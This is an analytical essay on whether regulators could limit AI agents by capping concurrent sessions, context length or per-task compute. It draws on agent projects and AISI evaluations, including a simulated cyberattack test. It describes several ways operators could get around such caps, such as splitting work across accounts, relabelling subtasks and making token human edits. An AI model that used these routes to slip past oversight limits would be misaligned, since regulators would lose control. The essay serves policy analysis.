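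It is harder to write a definition that rules out splitting work across accounts. In a small experiment, researchers at Anthropic used three personal subscriptions to write a computer-checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days and collaborated entirely through Prove2Me, an open platform for such proofs run by a Columbia University group, which breaks a project into proof obligations that humans and AI agents can tackle in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). Under a per-customer cap, the three accounts would have been treated as unrelated unless someone had checked who held them. If the accounts had been with three different AI companies, no single company would have had the full count.

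### Which sessions belong to one system?

A cap on all the sessions a company runs would avoid the question of which sessions belong together, but it wouldn't work for large providers, which serve millions of people. Setting it low enough to restrict a team of a hundred agents would shut down the service. If the cap were raised to keep the service running, the company could put a million sessions on a single project. Any cap aimed at teams of agents therefore has to apply to a unit smaller than the company.

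Aguirre's causal definition is one way to draw the line, since it separates conversations that can't affect each other, which his whole-cluster shortcut does not. The appendix to Keep the Future Human adds two rules that matter for teams. The first counts an earlier computation if it could have physically affected a later one, unless there is a clear reason to think it didn't. The second ends the chain where a human has made a significant change to what is passed on.

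The first rule is needed because agents often coordinate without sending each other messages. Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, including a file that one writes and another reads. This definition covers deliberate teams, but Reid and colleagues note that office assistants working for different people also interact through shared documents, calendars and code. If every such link counts, all the assistants in a large company might be one system, and so might every agent that reads and writes public code on the internet. A regulator would need to say how much influence makes agents part of the same system, and nobody has proposed a measure.

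Under the second rule, two teams of agents count as separate systems if a person reads the first team's results and substantially revises them before the second team starts. That seems right when the person exercises judgement, but the rule also gives operators a reason to employ people who make just enough changes for the teams to count as separate.

A regulator could instead group sessions by assignment, counting all those that work towards one goal together. This is closer to what people mean by a team and fits the purpose of limiting coordination. The weakness is that the operator decides how to describe the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that had to prove 60 mathematical statements, each building on others. An operator could describe that work as one project or as 60.

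Each agent in this team ran in an isolated virtual machine and could reach the model, a shared code repository and a shared database only through a gateway. The agents used the database to claim tasks and leave notes. Whoever ran the gateway could easily have identified the team and counted its agents exactly, but a model provider that received only the requests to the model would have had 1,000 streams of text and no direct record of what connected them. In this case Anthropic ran the gateway and also provided the model. A limit per project is probably most practical when a company is working on its own projects, and it also matters most there if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research.

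### What teams of agents have achieved

In Anthropic's 2025 research system, a lead agent plans the search, starts three to five sub-agents that look for information in parallel, and combines what they find. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* reports that the system scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test and cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 percent. It used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from using more tokens, and only part of it from running several sessions.

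The formal proofs of 2026 are much larger. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In August, dozens of Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Over 11 days, they generated about six billion output tokens, proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. A researcher gave occasional high-level instructions. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving the work to Prove2Me, where a shared graph recorded which statements depended on which and what remained to be proved. A cap on the number of agents would not have accounted for this change, even though the project's success depended on it.

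In October the company Axiom completed a bigger project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The humans contributed more than in the Fermat project, giving the agents an initial blueprint of the proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published the blueprint and code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

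The team of 1,000 that Martin describes, made up of one lead agent and 999 helpers, then repeated the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens. This was about nine times faster than the first run, but the team's size was not the only reason. It also used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, as well as the list of 60 statements to aim for.

None of these projects would have come near a limit meant for whole companies. The first Fermat run averaged about 6,300 output tokens per second. If the model has 10^11 active parameters (a guess, since Anthropic doesn't publish the number), writing those tokens took 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, slightly more than one H100's peak. Reading the input would add to this, perhaps a great deal, but even a hundredfold increase would leave the project at about a thousandth of Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s.

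A low enough cap on sessions per project could have applied to these projects. A cap of ten would have allowed the research system but blocked the 11-day and 24-day teams as they were run. A cap of 100 would probably have blocked only the team of 1,000, since "dozens" suggests the other two teams used fewer than 100 sessions.

Whether such a cap would have prevented the result is another matter. The second Fermat run needed about two billion output tokens. Writing that many would take at least this long:

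| Cap on sessions | At 50 tokens per second | At 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46 days | 3 days |
| 100 | 4.6 days | 7.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 11 hours | 44 minutes |

These are minimum times, because agents also wait for the computer to check their proofs and for each other's results. The real team averaged only 19 tokens per second per agent. If its model wrote at 50 tokens per second, then on average fewer than 400 of the 1,000 agents were writing at once, and a cap of 400 that counted only agents that were writing would hardly have affected the team. A cap of ten at the same speed would have stretched a day's work to at least a month and a half. At 750 tokens per second, ten sessions could have written everything in three days, if so few agents could keep track of the whole proof.

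The right limit on concurrent sessions would also change quickly. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours and measured how many of their proposed changes were accepted into the shared code. With Claude Opus 4.6, the accepted share fell steeply as teams grew, and a team of 80 got few of its 980 changes accepted. Newer models got most of their changes accepted, in some cases mainly because the agents avoided editing each other's files, though every team's game was bad. A regulator who had studied only Opus 4.6 might reasonably have concluded that teams of 80 were too disorganised to need a limit.

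## Does a limit on context length restrict memory and long projects?

Early attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project, which suggests context length as another possible limit. A model works only from its training and what is in its context, so a shorter context gives it less to work with at any moment. A regulator could limit context length in the hope of making long plans and large bodies of material harder for AI to handle without affecting ordinary conversations. An agent that runs for weeks has to keep track of what it has already tried, and one that rewrites a bank's software has to account for how thousands of files fit together.

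"Context" can mean the most text a model is advertised to accept at once, the often much smaller amount used in a single call (one request to the model), or all the material agents draw on over a whole project. That material can include files, databases and notes that no single call could hold. The first Fermat run produced six billion output tokens, enough to fill a million-token context 6,000 times.

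If a legal limit applied only to the advertised maximum context length, a company could sell a short-context model and keep a longer-context version for its own research. A limit on the context length of each call would cover both versions. Limiting the information available to a whole project would be far more drastic, because the regulator would have to restrict what agents may save or look up, and most useful agents need to do both.

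### How well models use a million tokens

A context of about a million tokens is now standard. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that length for all four current Claude models, including the cheapest, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 had 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts 1,048,576, according to *Context window and pricing comparison*. Meta claims ten million for Llama 4 Scout, but aicentral's *The million token models* reports that the model's recall gets worse beyond one million.

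A limit of a million tokens would therefore change almost nothing. Prices already discourage requests of that length. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens, but doubles the rate for the whole request if it contains more than 272,000 tokens. Reading 800,000 tokens costs $12.80 in one request, but a total of $6.40 if they are split equally among four.

Models also reason about long texts much less well than their advertised maximum context lengths suggest. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The best models were nearly perfect at recall (finding a fact stated in the text) but much worse at state tracking (working out the result of a long series of changes, such as where a ball ends up after many swaps of the cups). At 512,000 tokens, frontier models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often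 did no better than simple baselines on three of the six state-tracking tasks. Models also had trouble learning patterns from many examples, such as a chess player's style from past games. Scores on state tracking and pattern learning fell by as much as 80 percent between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, though, and a short program can track any number of cup swaps. Their results measure what a model can do with its context alone, so they probably understate what an agent with tools can do.

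Other tests found similar weaknesses. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at 128,000 tokens and more. Several did well on the easy versions of the tasks, but scores dropped sharply as the tasks got harder. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 became less accurate even between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and made least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

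Training a model to handle long contexts can also make it worse at short tasks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compares long- and short-context versions of two open model families, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context version did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. If this also holds for frontier models, which is uncertain, a limit on context length could lead developers to build models that are slightly better at short tasks.

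### Memory is only a rough check

A long context takes up memory, so a regulator might try to infer its length from the memory an operator uses. In a standard transformer, the KV cache for one session takes up

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both a key and a value. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. At 131,072 tokens, it takes up 43 GB, nearly a third as much memory as the weights.

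An inspector who found 500 GB of cache for this model couldn't tell whether it held eleven sessions of 131,072 tokens or about 150 sessions of 10,000. Storing each value in one byte would halve the cache without shortening the context.

The model's design can affect the cache's size even more. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, but they share keys and values in groups of eight. If each head had its own, the cache would be eight times as large, or 344 GB at the same context length. DeepSeek-V3 has a smaller cache because it compresses the keys and values.

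Other models use a sliding window, which lets a layer refer back only to the most recent tokens. ApX lists a 30-layer version of Google's Gemma 4 in which 25 of the layers have a window of 1,024 tokens. The other five can refer to the whole text, and *Primers • Gemma 4* notes that the last layer is always one of these. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* gives the family's maximum context as 256,000 tokens. If all layers stored the same amount per token, the cache at that length would be about a sixth of the size needed if all 30 layers could refer to the whole text.

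Some designs replace the cache with a fixed-size state that the model updates as it processes tokens. A session then needs the same amount of memory after ten million tokens as after a thousand, although the state can't preserve every detail. A cap on memory per session would favour these designs without limiting how many tokens they process. A legal limit would have to be based on the number of tokens instead, including, for a fixed-size state, every token processed since the operator last cleared it.

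### Notes, files and search

An agent can also keep material outside its context and fetch the parts it needs. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this with GPT-5, which had a context of 272,000 tokens. They asked questions about 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million tokens in total) and about collections of code (23,000 to 4.2 million). They also gave the model a list of 131,000 tokens whose entries it had to classify and total up, and one of 32,000 tokens from which it had to work out pairs of entries. The scores are percentages:

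| Method | Documents | Code | Totals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the context | 0 | 24 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Keyword search | 51 | 22 | 38 | 24.7 |
| Material in files | 94 | 64 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Summaries | 70.5 | 58 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Recursive calls | 91.3 | 62 | 56 | 58 |

The first method scored zero on the documents because they were at least 22 times as long as the model's context. When the same material was in files, a coding agent answered 94 percent of the questions, so a context limit would do little to prevent this kind of work. Files helped much less with totals and pairs, where nearly every entry matters and finding a few relevant passages isn't enough. Keyword search also requires the agent to guess which words the relevant passage contains.

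Files also preserve an agent's progress. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) interrupted coding agents three quarters of the way through a task and deleted their entire history. Agents that kept the code they had written finished 71.9 percent of the tasks in the remaining steps, compared with 15.6 percent for agents that had to start again from the original code.

A context limit gives developers a reason to have agents keep written notes in place of a longer context. This helps oversight because people can read the notes, unlike a KV cache. A limit on tokens per second, by contrast, rewards reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

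### Summaries

When an agent's history approaches the limit, a model can summarise it and continue from the summary. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this as the dominant method for long-running agents, and notes that the software usually summarises long before the context is full, because quality falls as the context grows. Most agents therefore already work under a context limit set by their own software.

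Summarising an agent's history even once can make it fail tasks it could otherwise solve. Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway, and had one of twelve models summarise its history in a tenth of the length. The agent then continued from the summary and the original instructions. On average it solved 56.7 percent of the tasks, and 68.5 percent with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some summaries left out findings, so the agent repeated work until it ran out of steps. Others presented a tentative finding as settled, and the agent stopped too early.

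The losses depended on the kind of task. When the interruption came three quarters of the way through, the agent solved 86.1 percent of the coding tasks but 34.6 percent of the web search tasks. Much of the progress on a coding task is in the saved code, while the evidence gathered in a web search is mostly in the history.

The test was harsher than normal use in two ways. The agent could take no more steps than in its original successful run, so it had no spare steps to recover lost information. The coding histories were also short, averaging 2,300 to 5,500 tokens before the cut, which left room for only a few hundred tokens of summary. Under a limit of 200,000 tokens, an agent could keep a far more detailed summary. Developers can also train agents to write better summaries, as in *CompactionRL* (2026), where changing only the summariser made a large difference to how many tasks the agent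 completed.

*EdgeBench* (2026) is a more direct test of a legal limit. ByteDance's Seed team gave agents difficult tasks in science, software and other fields and let them work for 12 hours. On 42 of the tasks, the team ran Claude Opus 4.8 with the same files and software but a context of either 200,000 or a million tokens. The version with the longer context scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

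Late in a run, scores rise so slowly that a gap of 4.4 points can take hours to close. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 with the long context scored 45.7 after four hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after twelve. If the shorter context also lowered the score by 4.4 points across all these tasks, an agent would need twelve hours to match the score the long-context version reached in about five. A limit of 200,000 tokens could therefore more than double the time needed to reach a given score, at least late in a run. Newer models would soon make up for this, however. GPT-5.5 scored seven to nine points higher than GPT-5.4 throughout, although the team summarised both models' histories at 256,000 tokens.

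Summaries can also lose instructions, which is a separate risk from worse performance. Chen and colleagues gave the agent its original instructions again after each summary, but in practice people also give instructions while an agent is working. A summary could omit one of these, such as a warning not to touch a certain folder, just as it can omit a finding. A stricter limit would mean more summaries and more chances for this to happen.

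### Recursive calls

Zhang and colleagues propose keeping the whole input outside the model's context. The software stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only its length, its opening and a way to access the rest. The model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. Further code combines the answers, which can also stay in variables, so only a short extract of the printed results enters the main context.

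With this method, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered 91.3 percent of the questions about the 1,000 documents, at an average cost of $0.99. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would have cost $1.50 to $2.75. The recursive system was cheaper because its code could skip documents that looked irrelevant.

Recursive calls had their biggest lead over the other methods in the table on pairs, where they scored 58 and keyword search scored 24.7. Letting the calls make further calls, up to three levels deep, raised the score to 76. The open model Qwen3-Coder scored only 23.1 with one level and gained nothing from more, partly because it made many programming errors that spread to the calls below. How well recursion works therefore depends on the model's programming skill, which has improved quickly since.

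A cap on concurrency wouldn't prevent recursion either. In these experiments the calls ran one after another, so even a system that made thousands of them needed only a few open sessions at a time.

Later work has made recursion part of the model itself. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model writes special markers to open a call and to return its result. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes calls that each work in their own local context and pass back only an answer. Any other information in that context is lost, even if another part of the project needed it.

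Dividing the work poorly can also lose information. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes a model, fine-tuned to handle long documents, that had to find the most common words in a text. It discarded information when it combined partial results, and its score fell as the documents got longer.

A regulator could respond by adding up the tokens in all the calls that contribute to an answer. That would cover recursive calls, but also an agent that reads files for a week, so the rule would in effect limit total tokens per task rather than context length.

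### Text as images

An operator could also fit more text into the same number of tokens. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) does this with pictures of pages. Its encoder divides a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 vision tokens. A vision token is a list of numbers, so it can carry more information than a text token.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens each. When a page had up to ten times as many text tokens as vision tokens, the model reproduced about 97 percent of the text. At nearly twenty times, accuracy fell to 59 percent, though only four pages were that long. If the tenfold result held for long inputs, a model limited to 100,000 tokens could take in a million tokens of text, with about 30,000 of them wrong.

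So far there is little reason to expect that it would. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) garbled the words and sentences on the pages so that the model couldn't guess them from the surrounding language. Its accuracy fell from about 90 percent to 20 percent. The model would probably also misread account numbers and passwords, since it can't guess those from the surrounding text either. It also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens. Wei and colleagues themselves say that reading text back isn't enough to show that a model can use a compressed context.

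These results come from one early model, and later models may do better. A regulator could count the text in a picture as if the operator had entered it as text. But a developer could train a model to compress text directly into lists of numbers, which would leave no picture to check.

### Facts that belong together

All these substitutes work best when a model can handle the material one piece at a time. They should work less well when it must consider together several facts that are far apart, and the processing required can then grow quickly.

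Suppose an agent has ten million tokens of material and must compare every passage with every other. With a million-token context, it can cut the material into 20 pieces of 500,000 tokens and load two at a time. There are 190 pairs of pieces, so it reads 190 million tokens. With a 100,000-token context, it needs 200 smaller pieces, which form 19,900 pairs, and reads about two billion tokens. The table also shows the result for groups of three, using pieces a third as long as the context. The calculations leave out the room needed for instructions and answers.

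| Passages considered together | Tokens read with a context of 1 million | Tokens read with a context of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 million | 10 million |
| Two | 190 million | 2 billion |
| Three | 4.1 billion | 446 billion |

Cutting the context length to a tenth doesn't increase the amount of reading if each passage can be read separately, but multiplies it by about ten if every pair of passages must be read together, and by about a hundred if every group of three must be. At the $4 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, reading the pairs would cost about $760 with the long context and $8,000 with the short one. The cost of reading the groups of three would rise from $16,000 to $1.8 million.

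An agent can often avoid this brute force. In the pairs test by Zhang and colleagues, a recursive system could have a model label each entry separately and then use ordinary code to match the labels. The code can compare millions of short labels without using any context. This works when the agent knows beforehand what to look for and a label can express it.

It works less well when nobody knows which facts belong together, for example when an odd measurement in one experiment explains the failure of another. A label or summary written before anyone suspects the connection will probably leave out the detail that matters. A context limit would probably slow this kind of work the most, but a model can fail even with everything in its context. In the pairs test, GPT-5 scored 0.1 when it read the whole list directly, although the list took up only 32,000 tokens.

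A regulator who wanted to restrict such work would need a limit far below today's maximums. The 200,000-token limit in EdgeBench slowed the agents down, but they kept improving for all twelve hours. That comparison gives little idea of what a 20,000-token limit would do.

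## Can each task be given a compute budget?

A task budget is a ceiling on the tokens or FLOP that an operator may use on one assigned task, at whatever speed. An agent with a short context can still work on a task for weeks, but a task budget would eventually stop it. Under a rate limit, an operator who is willing to wait can use any amount. A budget of ten million output tokens would run out in a single session after 2.3 days at 50 tokens per second, or after 3.7 hours at 750.

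For a model with 10^11 active parameters, processing ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP if we ignore attention. But for agents, budgets in tokens and in FLOP can differ widely. After each tool call, the software typically sends the agent's whole history back to the model. If an agent makes 200 calls while its history grows steadily from nothing to 100,000 tokens, the calls contain about ten million input tokens. A server that has kept the KV cache only processes the 100,000 new ones, which takes about a hundredth of the FLOP. A budget in tokens therefore has to specify whether text counts again each time the model receives it.

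### Bounded services

The idea of giving each task limited resources is older than today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) argues that very capable AI could be a collection of services instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. Each service would "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and goals such as self-preservation or acquiring resources would only hinder it. Drexler also suggests that developers penalise computation when they optimise a system, and set the penalty to shape the system instead of to match the real price of computation. Planning takes computation, so a high enough penalty would tend to remove any planning that the task doesn't need.

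Drexler describes these bounds as features of a system's design and doesn't propose a legal ceiling. He expects competition to produce them, since wasted computation costs money. This has proved only partly right. His example of an efficient translation system that could never plan a route doesn't describe today's leading models, which use the same weights to translate, plan and program. Companies also now let agents use billions of tokens on one project if the result is worth the cost.

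Tasks that are each bounded can also add up to an unbounded total. Drexler thinks AI research can keep improving AI through many loosely coupled activities, without any single system that improves itself. He welcomes this because people can supervise the resulting products without slowing the research. But a regulator who wants to slow the research might achieve very little by capping the compute for each task.

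### Output Compute

Aguirre's cap on total computation is meant to cover the whole chain of work. The appendix to *Keep the Future Human* calls the capped quantity Output Compute. It recursively applies the same causal rule that could group agents into one system. If an AI system produced one of the inputs, the computation behind that input counts too, as does the computation behind that system's own inputs, back to the last "significant change to the input" by a human.

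Suppose one model uses ten million tokens to survey the scientific literature, another uses five million to turn the survey into a plan, and a third uses one million to write a report from the plan. The report's Output Compute includes the compute used to generate all 16 million tokens and to train all three models. If a person substantially rewrites the plan before the third model sees it, the Output Compute includes only the compute used to generate the last million tokens and to train the third model.

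Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP is far too high for a task budget. If training a model took half of that, the other half would be enough to generate 2.5 × 10^15 tokens at 10^11 active parameters, or about 400,000 times the output of the first Fermat project. A cap this high restricts almost nothing except training. To restrain individual tasks, a regulator would have to count inference separately and set a much lower limit, since generating even the Fermat project's output took only about 10^21 FLOP. The regulator could still use Aguirre's causal rule to decide which computations to add together.

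### What agents do with more tokens

Researchers who test AI systems usually cap the tokens per task to save money, so their results show what a legal budget might restrain.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports results for five models, each of which made five attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Three were still making progress when they reached the cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off, apparently because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps on average. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that no model finished the whole attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. A budget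 of 10 million would therefore have prevented every complete run, as long as the agent couldn't continue in a new task.

AISI also has a set of 71 shorter hacking puzzles. About 8 percent of them needed more than ten million tokens, and all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving at 50 million. AISI converts such results into a time horizon. Here, that means how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best current models, the horizon is about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

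A limit of 2.5 million tokens would thus make the longest feasible task about seven times shorter. AISI had earlier found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months even at that budget. If this continued, models restricted to 2.5 million tokens would reach a 14-hour horizon after a delay of about 13 months, and a regulator would have to keep lowering the budget to delay them further.

In mathematics, software and medicine, the effect of a budget depends heavily on the kind of work. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, more tokens than researchers usually allow:

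| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

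The two software tests gained little because their usual budgets were already large. AISI did find that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased software scores by about 25 percent. A one-million-token budget would therefore restrict these programming tasks, but a 16-million-token budget would hardly affect them. On the medical questions, every model's score levelled off within 16,000 tokens. AISI attributes these differences to extra computation helping most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. If that is right, a uniform budget would mainly restrict hacking, mathematics and programming.

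The mathematics result is the least certain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. The scoring was also generous, since models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct. In half of the runs, the model got feedback on whether each answer was right. In the other half it got none, so a user would have had to work out which answer to trust.

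Much larger software projects need much larger budgets. In MirrorCode, a test that the research group Epoch AI developed with the evaluator METR, an agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The rebuilt program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The original programs were probably in the models' training data, though the models also rebuilt some that they showed no sign of having memorised. Epoch AI's current leaderboard allows ten billion tokens per attempt, a thousand times the ten-million-token budget that would have stopped the simulated cyberattack.

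AISI offers a rule of thumb that could help a regulator set a budget: an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. By this rule, a budget of ten million tokens would allow work that takes a person a few hours and rule out a week's work. The rule is very rough. It implies that an hour's task needs about a thousand times as many tokens as a minute's, but in the curve AISI fitted to its data, tokens grow no faster than human time, which would make the ratio at most 60.

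Even for a single task, the right budget is hard to set. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that a model's token use can vary widely when it answers the same question repeatedly, even if it is right every time. A budget near the average would cut off many ordinary runs, but a budget can also be so generous that it restricts nothing. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, confirms Ord's observation that extra inference stops helping at some point. That point moves as models improve. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets.

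### Twenty attempts at the same task

An operator whose agent runs out of budget could start the task again. Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance of succeeding within the budget. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so at least one succeeds about 64 percent of the time. The chance of success reaches 90 percent with 45 attempts and 99 percent with 90. Each attempt stays within the budget, but the operator uses 20, 45 or 90 times as much compute in total.

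The attempts may not be independent. A 5 percent average success rate could mean that the agent has a 10 percent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others. Twenty attempts at each task would then solve 44 percent of the tasks, and further attempts could never raise this above 50 percent. If the agent always solves 5 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, the success rate stays at 5 percent however many attempts it makes.

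The operator also has to recognise the successful attempt. A proof checker or a good set of software tests can do this automatically. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that extra attempts consistently improved results when a perfect checker picked out the successes. With a business strategy or a medical opinion, the operator may end up with 20 different answers and no automatic way to choose between them.

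McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt at a problem with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On FrontierMath, one attempt with ten million tokens solved 62.5 percent of the problems, and ten attempts with one million each solved 65.3 percent. A limit of one million tokens per attempt would therefore not have reduced the share of problems solved on this test, as long as the operator could start again and check the answers. The difference was much larger on Humanity's Last Exam, where ten short attempts solved 60.6 percent and one long attempt solved 41.7 percent.

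Short attempts only work if each is long enough to make progress. On FrontierMath, a single long attempt did better than short ones until the total budget reached about nine million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, it did better until the budget reached between 23 and 30 million. Newer models also gain less from restarting, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. For The Last Ones, AISI's results suggest that no number of ten-million-token attempts would have been enough if the agent had to start from scratch each time.

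### Subtasks, stored results and training

But an agent can usually save its work when the budget runs out, and the operator can assign the rest as a new task. Long runs are already split up this way. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the agent continued from a summary whenever the context exceeded 130,000 tokens. An operator could call each summary the start of a new task without changing how the agent works.

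Large projects often have natural subtasks too. The first Fermat project generated six billion output tokens and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems, an average of roughly 200,000 tokens per theorem. If each theorem counted as a task, most of the project might have fitted within a budget of one million output tokens per task. Some theorems must have taken far more than the average, but the agents could have split those into smaller ones.

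Operators can also reuse the results of earlier tasks. The second Fermat team needed only about two billion output tokens, partly because it started with 47 of the first team's lemmas. The regulator would have to decide whether to also count the tokens the first team used to produce those lemmas. If earlier work doesn't count, an operator can prepare for a task that needs a lot of compute by first assigning many smaller ones.

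A developer can even train a new model on the results of earlier tasks. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The model played 25,000 games against itself, using a search procedure that called the model thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the search's conclusions, which made it stronger even without searching. Repeating the cycle made it stronger again. A language-model developer could similarly use the full compute budget for a task on each of a million problems, keep the best solutions and train a new model on them. The new model might then solve similar problems in one short answer, well within the budget for one task.

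### Adding up linked tasks

Defenders of task budgets can reply that Aguirre's causal rule covers all these cases. It adds together subtasks that depend on each other, and it counts the work behind any lemma that a later proof uses. For a model trained on another model's outputs, it includes the training of both. Labeling one project as 29,500 tasks would therefore not reduce the compute counted for the final proof.

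To apply the rule, an operator would need a record of every computation and its inputs. Totals for each task are not enough, because tasks can share earlier work, and adding the totals would count that work more than once. Suppose a survey uses 10 million tokens, and ten subtasks each rely on it and use another 1 million. Each subtask's total is 11 million, and these add up to 110 million. The true total is 20 million, because the survey was done only once.

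Companies already keep some of the necessary records. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that many large companies tracked computation by project, but the industry had no standard way of documenting it. Microsoft points out that the usual monthly spending cap can't stop a runaway agent, because a company learns the total only after the run has finished. Microsoft's TokenOps system tracks the cost of each run and can stop or redirect a run in progress. A company with such a system could probably enforce a budget on a single run without much trouble.

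Following the links between runs is much harder. In the chapter of *Keep the Future Human* on limiting AI, Aguirre proposes a detailed technical standard for counting computation. Companies would begin with quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually attach a cryptographically attested total to every output. But a log can record only that an agent opened a file, not whether the file made any difference. Aguirre's rule is to count the file when in doubt. This prevents operators from hiding links, but it also counts a 50-million-token report that an agent opened and ignored.

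The totals would also grow over time. If AI agents wrote a programming library, the computation behind it would count towards the output of every later agent that used the library, and towards anything built on that output. After a few years, an ordinary request could have a larger total than today's biggest projects. The regulator could ignore links older than, say, a year, but a patient operator could then store results until the links expired. The record would also be incomplete whenever someone copied an answer from one company's model into another's without its history.

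### When does a human reset the count?

Cutting the chain at human changes keeps the totals from growing forever and fits the purpose of keeping people in control. The totals then depend on which changes count as "significant", which Aguirre doesn't define.

Merely approving an agent's work shouldn't reset the count, since the rule requires a change to the input. But the smallest change that qualifies is hard to specify. If the regulator measured the share of words changed, an employee could reset the count by rephrasing every sentence of a plan without changing anything that matters, while a mathematician who corrected one minus sign wouldn't reset it, even if the correction redirected the entire project.

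A lenient definition would make the budget easy to avoid. Suppose an operator has a project that needs a billion tokens and a budget of ten million per task. The operator can divide the project into 100 parts and have an employee edit the notes that pass from each part to the next. At five minutes for each of the 99 handovers, the editing would take about eight hours, or one day's work.

Requiring a thorough review would make this much more expensive. At normal reading speed, a person needs 52 hours to read a million tokens, so few reviewers could read everything an agent wrote between handovers. They would probably rely on a summary, most likely written by a model. A reviewer who understands the project might still make a real decision from it, but the file would look much the same if they had barely glanced at the summary.

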